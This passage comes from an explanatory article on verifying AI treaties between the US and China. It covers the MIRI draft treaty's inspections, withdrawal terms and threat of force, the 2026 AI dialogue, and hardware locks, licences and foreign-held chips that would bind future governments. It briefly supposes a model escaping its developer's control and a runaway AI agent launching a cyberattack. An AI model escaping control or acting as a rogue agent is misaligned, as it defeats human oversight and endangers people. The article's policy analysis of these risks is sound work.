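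The rules on chip production also let a new government harm its rival. Sales of chipmaking equipment between members need the council's consensus, so a president could block every sale to China and cite the risk of China leaving the treaty.

### Inspecting research

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with fewer calculations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number needed falls threefold each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 calculations today would take about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years, barely above the level at which monitoring begins. The draft therefore also restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, or that would help developers evade monitoring. Research on specific uses, such as medical diagnosis, remains legal.

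Each country would have an agency that warned researchers about the restrictions and penalised violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Overseeing these researchers may be manageable, because the leading AI companies employ perhaps 5,000 technical researchers, and only a few hundred may be critical to frontier work.

This is the easiest part of the treaty for a new government to abandon quietly. It could tell its agency to stop imposing penalties, as Trump told the attorney general not to enforce the TikTok law, and satellites would not detect the change. The draft also lets a researcher's own country oversee interviews, so the government could send officials to sit in on them. Their presence could keep a researcher quiet, as could that of company minders at METR's interviews.

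Whistleblowers are the best safeguard here. Member countries would have to offer asylum to people who exposed violations, and to their families. A new government that ignored its duty to protect whistleblowers at home still could not cancel another country's offer of asylum.

### Surprise visits and accusations

If someone produced credible evidence of a secret project, the council could order a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Each country would have to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the order requires consensus, so the United States and China could each block inspections of their own projects. The earlier version requires only a majority of the 15 members.

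Both versions also let the inspected country approve the members of the inspection team. The technical body would keep lists of acceptable inspectors to speed up approval, but a new government could start rejecting inspectors, as Iran did in 2023.

Accusations of cheating would meet the same obstacle. A government would have 36 hours to acknowledge a complaint and five days to explain itself. The council could then demand more monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions, but only after it had found a violation. Read literally, the rules let an accused council member veto that finding. The process would therefore work much better against a small country that the two powers both distrust than against either of them.

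Still, the draft does not depend entirely on the council. The United States and China would each run their own verification programme using satellites and other intelligence, and the technical body would have to give both of them everything it learned. A new government in Washington could dismantle the American programme, but China's would continue.

### Leaving the treaty

A government could withdraw from the draft treaty on 12 months' notice if it decided that "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. It alone would judge whether they had. Scher and colleagues adapted this language from earlier treaties such as the Chemical Weapons Convention, which requires 90 days' notice.

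The duties during that year are new. The departing country would have to disable its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or move them abroad to a place the council approved. A government leaving because AI had become too expensive to police might comply, but one leaving to build superintelligence would not. It would also gain little by giving notice, because it could stay in the treaty on paper and shut the inspectors out, as Russia did with New START. The drafters mention tougher exit terms, such as locks in the chips themselves, but chose to keep the deterrents in their text minimal.

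Congress could make it harder for a president to withdraw the United States hastily from an AI treaty. In 2023 it barred presidents from leaving NATO without a two-thirds vote in the Senate or a new act of Congress. No court has tested that law, and a similar one for AI would not stop a president who remained in the treaty and vetoed its inspections.

The draft's final deterrent is force. If credible evidence showed that any country, member or not, was trying to build superintelligence, a member could sabotage the project with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. The other members would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the attack, but an attacker with a seat could presumably veto a finding that it had acted wrongly. A new government could use this article as a pretext to strike a rival, even though the article forbids pursuing territory or regime change.

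The precedents that Scher and colleagues cite include the 2025 strikes on Iran and the 1998 American and British bombing of Iraq. In both cases the attackers damaged their targets and the inspectors lost access. UN inspectors left Iraq just before the bombing and did not return for four years. An attack could destroy a data centre that a new government had seized, but afterwards outsiders might know much less about the country's remaining chips.

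### Would a great power sign?

The most common objection to the treaty is that no great power would accept it. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority, partly because the plan allowed no veto over punishments. The newer MIRI draft includes vetoes, which address the Soviet objection but also protect countries that break the treaty.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist yet. They argue that it would exist if leaders understood the danger, since even a 10% chance of human extinction should motivate them. They also think halting alone would achieve little. An American pause might last six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a joint pause might last a couple of years without enforcement elsewhere. They suggest starting with declarations, hotlines and exchanges of information, and adding binding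 limits only later.

Under the MIRI Technical Governance Team's proposal, members would get access to supervised chips, while countries that refused to join or later left would face trade restrictions and a shrinking stock of ageing hardware. American companies design most AI chips, one Taiwanese company makes almost all the processors, and one Dutch company makes the machines needed to print the most advanced ones. If the countries that control this supply chain kept cooperating, almost nobody else could build a rival one.

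This is persuasive for a small or medium-sized country, but much less so for the United States or China, because the plan relies on both to enforce the penalties. If a new American government withdrew, the plan would no longer cover Nvidia either.

Critics can also fairly say the penalties are too vague. The draft lists possible responses to a violation but does not specify which breach leads to which penalty, so a government planning to cheat could hope for a mild one. The authors reply in part that the explicit threat of force makes the consequences clearer than they are in most treaties. They admit that withdrawal is a hard problem, since sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If Anyone Builds It is even more open about the drafters' limited expertise: "We are not policymakers and we are not well-versed in international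 law."

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The two countries have actually agreed to far less. In September 2026, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

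In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) from Sputnik, the Russian state news agency. The direct channel would let each government promptly warn the other about serious incidents. When Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19, they agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026).

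The announced terms don't let either country inspect the other's models, chips or laboratories, or stop its training runs. They set no limit on computing power and no penalty for failing to report an incident. Each government apparently decides for itself what counts as a serious incident. If a Chinese model escaped its developer's control, Beijing could choose not to warn Washington, and American officials would have no right to inspect.

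The channel could still prevent a disaster by helping a government learn in time that a strange cyberattack came from a runaway AI agent and not a hostile army. Scher and colleagues outline a staged plan in which secure communication between the two governments comes well before any binding limit. The same stage includes confidential yearly disclosures about high-consequence AI systems and advance notice of large training runs, but neither government has announced anything similar.

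Bessent said the dialogue began at Trump's direction, so the next president could end it by sending nobody to the meetings. The Biden administration held one formal session of AI talks with China, in Geneva in May 2024. An incident channel can also fail without a change of leadership. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, and Beijing declined.

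## Commitments held in chips or in another country's data centres

Inspectors and hotlines help only while governments cooperate. Two proposals would make it harder for a new leader to abandon a commitment on AI. One would equip AI chips with a lock that even their owner could not open before a set date. The other would keep a country's chips in foreign data centres, where the host could seize or disable them if the country broke the commitment.

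### A second processor beside each chip

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), the first of three linked reports, describes a security system with two main parts. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can check the data and instructions going in and out against a set of rules. A sealed enclosure protects both the processor and the AI chip. If someone breaks in, sensors wipe the secret keys that the processor uses to sign its reports. Designers could also make the enclosure blow microscopic fuses that ruin the AI chip. The sensors are separate from the processor so that nobody can set them off remotely.

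Suppose the rule limits any training run to 10^26 calculations. Each chip does only a small part of a large run, so its guarantee processor has to count the other chips' work as well. Each processor keeps a log of the calculations behind the data it holds and attaches the log to any result it sends to another chip. The receiving processor merges the two logs and counts each chip's work once. When the total reaches the limit, the processors block further work. A developer could also use the logs to prove that it had stayed under the limit without revealing the exact total or the model's design.

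A developer might try to evade a limit on training calculations by stopping at the limit, saving the half-trained model and loading it back in as if it were new data. To prevent this, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) suggests holding large amounts of outside data for about three months before use, unless an auditor has confirmed its source. Training a model with ten times the permitted calculations this way would then take roughly two and a half years.

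The processor can enforce only rules about things it can detect, such as the number of calculations it performs. It cannot detect whether someone looking for flaws in a hospital's software wants to repair them or exploit them, so the system suits a limit on training much better than a ban on misuse.

### Who signs a new rule

A guarantee processor accepts new rules only if they carry the right digital signatures. In the simplest arrangement considered in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), a few major states or blocs must all sign. A new leader in one of them could not loosen the rules alone, but could block the others from tightening them.

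The alternative is to require signatures from a minimum number of a group's members. If any four of five states could approve a change, no single government could block it. But four of them could also agree on a rule that slowed only the fifth state's chips. For this reason, Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto.

Owners could avoid a stricter rule by never installing it, so each set of rules would expire after, say, three months. A chip with expired rules would stop working or fall back to a short list of permitted uses. But a leader who refused to sign any rules could then shut down everyone's chips within three months and demand concessions to restart them. Aarne and Petrie would therefore let a majority of the signatories extend the existing rules. A new leader could then block changes to the rules but could not loosen them or stop the chips. This improves on the draft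 AI treaty, under which one hostile government could paralyse the organisation.

After everyone had agreed on a stricter rule, a majority might secretly extend the old one and keep using it in some of its own data centres. Chips could report which rules they were running, but a government could claim that the chips still running the old rule had gone missing.

### A lock its owner cannot open

Rival governments may not want to share control of each other's chips. For them, Petrie and colleagues suggest a binding commitment. The owner chooses a rule and a period, and cannot remove the rule until the period ends. Outsiders can verify through the chips that the rule is in place, so another country can make the same commitment in return.

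Governments already lock some weapons. Patell and Guest mention permissive action links, which prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorisation. A binding commitment would restrain the government itself, whereas these locks restrain individuals and still allow the military as a whole to launch.

A binding commitment also differs from an operating licence, which a chip would need to keep running. The chip would stop when its licence expired, whereas the expiry of a binding commitment would only end the restriction on the chip. A licence is a better off-switch than a stop signal, because the chip's owner could block the signal but could not forge a new licence. A binding commitment gives no foreign government an off-switch, which should make it easier for a great power to accept.

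Petrie and colleagues add that countries could promise to renew their commitments some time before they expire, so that a refusal would serve as a warning. Suppose the United States and China lock their chips against large training runs for twelve months at a time, and promise to renew each lock at least three months before it expires. These periods and the dates below are invented.

- **January 1, 2028:** Both countries lock their chips until January 1, 2029.
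- **October 1, 2028:** Both renew on the last permitted day, which extends the locks to January 1, 2030.
- **January 20, 2029:** A new American president who opposes the agreement takes office but cannot open the locks.
- **October 1, 2029:** The president lets the deadline pass. China can tell from the chips' reports that the United States has not renewed.
- **January 1, 2030:** The American locks open.

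The lock holds the new president to the old promise for a little over eleven months, and China gets three months' warning. How long the promise binds a new leader depends on when they take power. A leader who took power the day before a renewal deadline could refuse to renew the next day and be free of the promise three months later, while one who took power the day after a renewal would have to wait 15 months.

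Under the draft treaty, a government that seized a large data centre could finish a forbidden training run in little more than a day. A working lock would make the president wait three months, until January. During that time, China could negotiate, organise sanctions or decline to renew its own lock, so that both countries' chips would unlock on the same day. The United States could also prepare its code and data so that the run could start on New Year's Day.

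A missed deadline is an imperfect warning, because the president might only be bargaining and China could overreact. The duty to renew early is also only a promise, since Petrie and colleagues think it would be difficult to enforce on the chips themselves. One country would also have to renew first. If China renewed in September and the United States refused in October, China's chips would be locked throughout 2030 while America's would not be.

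Petrie and colleagues propose that the countries take turns, each locking a small batch of chips at a time. If each batch were a tenth of a country's chips and China went first, China would have at most one extra tenth locked when the Americans stopped.

A simple model by Aarne and Petrie explains why such a head start matters. Give the agreement a value of 1 to each side. Let W be the value of winning an AI race, D the chance that the race ends in catastrophe for both, and p the chance that the first side to break the agreement wins if there is no catastrophe. Staying in the agreement is better if

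W × (1 − D) × p < 1.

If winning is worth 1.5 and the chance of catastrophe is 10%, a side should stay unless its chance of winning is above 74%. Two evenly matched countries whose locks opened on the same day would each have about a 50% chance, so both should prefer to renew. But if winning is worth 2, the threshold drops to 56%, and a small head start could tempt one of them to leave. Losing the race is also no better than a catastrophe in this model, so a government that found losing tolerable would be more willing to leave and race.

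### Chips as a hostage

Patell and Guest's version needs no new hardware. The United States would place a large number of AI chips in a country over which it has little control and keep using them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host country could seize or destroy the chips. Patell and Guest had promises of military restraint in mind, but the same arrangement could back a promise to halt training. They think the United States is very unlikely to accept the idea today and identify three difficulties with it.

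The first question is when to give the chips back. If the agreement set a date, an aggressive government could wait for it and break the promise the next day. Remote access helps because a country that can still use its chips has less reason to demand their return, so the arrangement could continue indefinitely. Alternatively, the host could return them some years after the United States had built AI of a specified power, which would at least give other countries time to catch up or negotiate.

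The parties also have to agree on how large the hostage should be. One big enough to deter a future government may be too big for the present one to hand over. The power shift problem makes this worse, because chips that seem precious now may not seem so later. Patell and Guest suggest adding to the hostage as the economy grows, or using something that AI cannot make more plentiful, such as historical artefacts. Chips have an advantage over money or artefacts, though, because losing them would leave the country with less computing power for the project that broke its promise.

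A country strong enough to threaten its rivals might take back its chips in another country by force. The host could destroy them as soon as it noticed an attack, so an aggressor that wanted to keep its chips would have to strike its rival and the data centre at the same time, which is harder than striking either alone.

Holding a country's chips abroad as collateral is weaker against a change of leadership than a mechanism that prevents a breach, because a new leader can still break the promise and forfeit the chips. A leader who cared less about the chips, or more about winning, might do so. The host country's government can also change, and a new one might seize the chips without any breach or quietly return them in exchange for a trade deal.

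Combining the two proposals would solve part of this. If the chips abroad needed regular licences, a host that suspected a breach could withhold the next licence, then issue it later if the suspicion proved wrong. This would give the host an option between doing nothing and destroying billions of dollars' worth of equipment.

### What a lock adds to inspection

Plans for verifying international AI agreements call for on-site inspectors more often than for technical mechanisms such as kill switches. Of the eight plans compared in *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), seven include on-site inspectors, four verification mechanisms on the chips, four kill switches and three expiring licences.

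Koopmanschap and Barten divide the job into keeping monitored chips within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that are already hidden. They consider the first two technically manageable, even if dangerous models come to need fewer chips. If inspectors could not tell what a data centre was doing, its operator could cut the power to every chip from a single point. Few companies can make advanced chips, so governments could monitor the factories or, in the worst case, halt production.

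But cutting the power requires the cooperation of the people who control the building. A new government could order the inspectors out and keep the power on, as Iran kept its nuclear programme after restricting inspectors' access. A lock would keep working after the inspectors left. Koopmanschap and Barten set aside legal and political obstacles to focus on technical feasibility, so their comparison does not count this advantage of locks.

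Hidden chips are expected to be the first problem to become unmanageable. The research institute Epoch AI used public sources to identify data centres holding 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It searched only for large sites, and a government with spies and satellites would find more. Epoch could also trace 15.7 million chips to the companies that owned them, but that leaves hundreds of thousands, and possibly millions, with no known owner. Satellites may miss smaller data centres, and a lock on declared chips would not restrict undeclared ones.

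### How soon the locks could work

Some of the components existed when Petrie and Aarne reviewed them in April 2025. Nvidia's chips already offered confidential computing, which encrypts the work on a chip and provides proof of how the chip is configured. Two companies, EQTY Lab and Mithril Security, were developing ways to use such features to record how a model was trained. Researchers had also built a prototype for testing a model without showing the questions to the developer or the model to the examiner. But confidential computing did not yet work across several AI chips at once, and frontier training needs many thousands. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still considered it an open question whether outside measurements could verify every chip that lacks its own security features.

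Petrie and Aarne estimated that a working version would take a research programme of $10 million to $100 million. Their figures for its four main projects add up to between about 50 and 90 person-years, before anyone combines the results. The time needed to deploy it depends mostly on whether existing chips can be adapted:

| Approach | Estimated time |
|---|---|
| Update the chips' built-in software or add parts to existing machines, if this proves straightforward | 2 to 4 years |
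| Build the system into new chips and wait for them to displace older ones in frontier AI | 3.7 to 7.9 years from when the manufacturer starts work |

They wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for the data centres that companies planned to build before 2030. By their estimate, a manufacturer that began work on the built-in version in December 2026 would finish between mid-2030 and late 2034.

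The faster estimate is for Petrie and Aarne's programme, which aims for a tamper-evident enclosure, one that reveals when someone has broken in. This is enough to catch a government that cheats secretly, but it would not stop a new leader, such as the American president in the example, from breaking the locks openly and carrying on training. To prevent that, the enclosure has to disable the chip before anyone can get around the rule. Petrie and Aarne suggest that an enclosure able to withstand a hostile state might need a separate project.

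The main obstacle may be adoption rather than technology. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that governing AI through chips depends above all on persuading countries and manufacturers to adopt the necessary features. It suggests starting with subsidised trials in public services such as health care.

American export policy may create demand sooner. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved in March 2026, would require location checks on advanced chips sent abroad to stop smugglers diverting them to China, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The committee's text would give the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. Rehman (2026), who disclaims legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the bill would let the department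 choose periodic audits instead of technology built into the chip. He also objects that owners could move smuggled chips before an audit they knew was coming.

The strictest option would require each chip to reply to a signal so that its rough location could be worked out. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the bill, said Nvidia staff had told him they could track the chips, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The staff put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

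By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the measure to the annual defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The defence bill had not yet passed, but Congress has passed one every year for half a century. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that the Senate had separately approved paying people who report chip smuggling 10% to 30% of the resulting fines. Such rewards could help find chips that satellites miss.

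None of this would commit the United States to anything. The Chip Security Act covers exported chips and deals with their location rather than what they compute. It might help a future lock most by leading to chips that can reliably prove their identity, which both location checks and binding commitments need. The US government has an obvious reason to require that of foreign customers but, so far, much less reason to lock its own chips.

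### What a short term can and cannot fix

A short, renewable term does little to control chips outside the scheme. A government could renew its locks on time for years while training a forbidden model on chips it had never declared. Each renewal would let other countries count the locked chips and ask about any that had disappeared, but it would not help them find the missing ones.

Physical tampering is a serious problem because the government that wants to break the lock also has possession of the chip. Petrie and Aarne note that people have reportedly defeated some of the seals used in nuclear inspections. Tampering could also begin in the factory. If inspectors examined one chip in every thousand, the chance that they would pick at least one from a batch of 1,000 altered chips is

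1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63,

or 63%. Rival countries might also suspect the manufacturer of leaving a hidden way in. Aarne and Petrie suggest giving each chip two guarantee processors, one from each side, and blocking the chip's output if they disagree. In their illustration, this raises the cost of the system from 5% to 10% of the chip's price.

A software flaw that opened every lock at once would be worse. The country that found it could start training immediately while its rival's chips were still locked. This is one reason Aarne and Petrie think an agreement that only verifies what chips do might be more stable than one that enforces rules. If both sides' chips are free to run anything, the honest side can respond as soon as it detects cheating. A shorter lock reduces this danger but doesn't remove it. In the American and Chinese example, the honest country would be stuck for at most 15 months,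 whereas with a ten-year lock it could lose the race while its chips were still locked.

The effect of a shorter term on the risk from a stolen or misused shutdown power depends on what happens when the term ends. If chips stop without a new licence, a shorter term gives a hostile official, or a thief who had disabled the licensing system, more frequent opportunities to cut off a country's AI. Aarne and Petrie would reduce this risk by accepting a licence from any one of several major states, so a chip would stop only if all of them refused. If chips instead become unrestricted when the term ends, nobody needs a shutdown power. A thief who used stolen keys to impose a harmful rule could also do less damage if the rule expired within months.

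A short term is most useful when a rule is bad. The people who write a training limit could set it so low that it blocks harmless research, or leave a security flaw that nobody can repair while the lock lasts. Aarne and Petrie consider a safeguard under which rules could only become looser. That would protect owners from increasingly oppressive rules but prevent governments from responding to a newly discovered danger. With a twelve-month term, both countries can correct a mistake in either direction at the next renewal.

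Once a lock expires, a new leader can drop the rule it enforced, whether the rule was good or bad. A five-year lock would outlast an American presidential term, but its limit on calculations would permit more capable models each year. If better algorithms keep cutting the calculations needed for a given capability to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, a limit set in 2028 would by 2033 permit models that would have needed 243 times (3^5) as many calculations in 2028.
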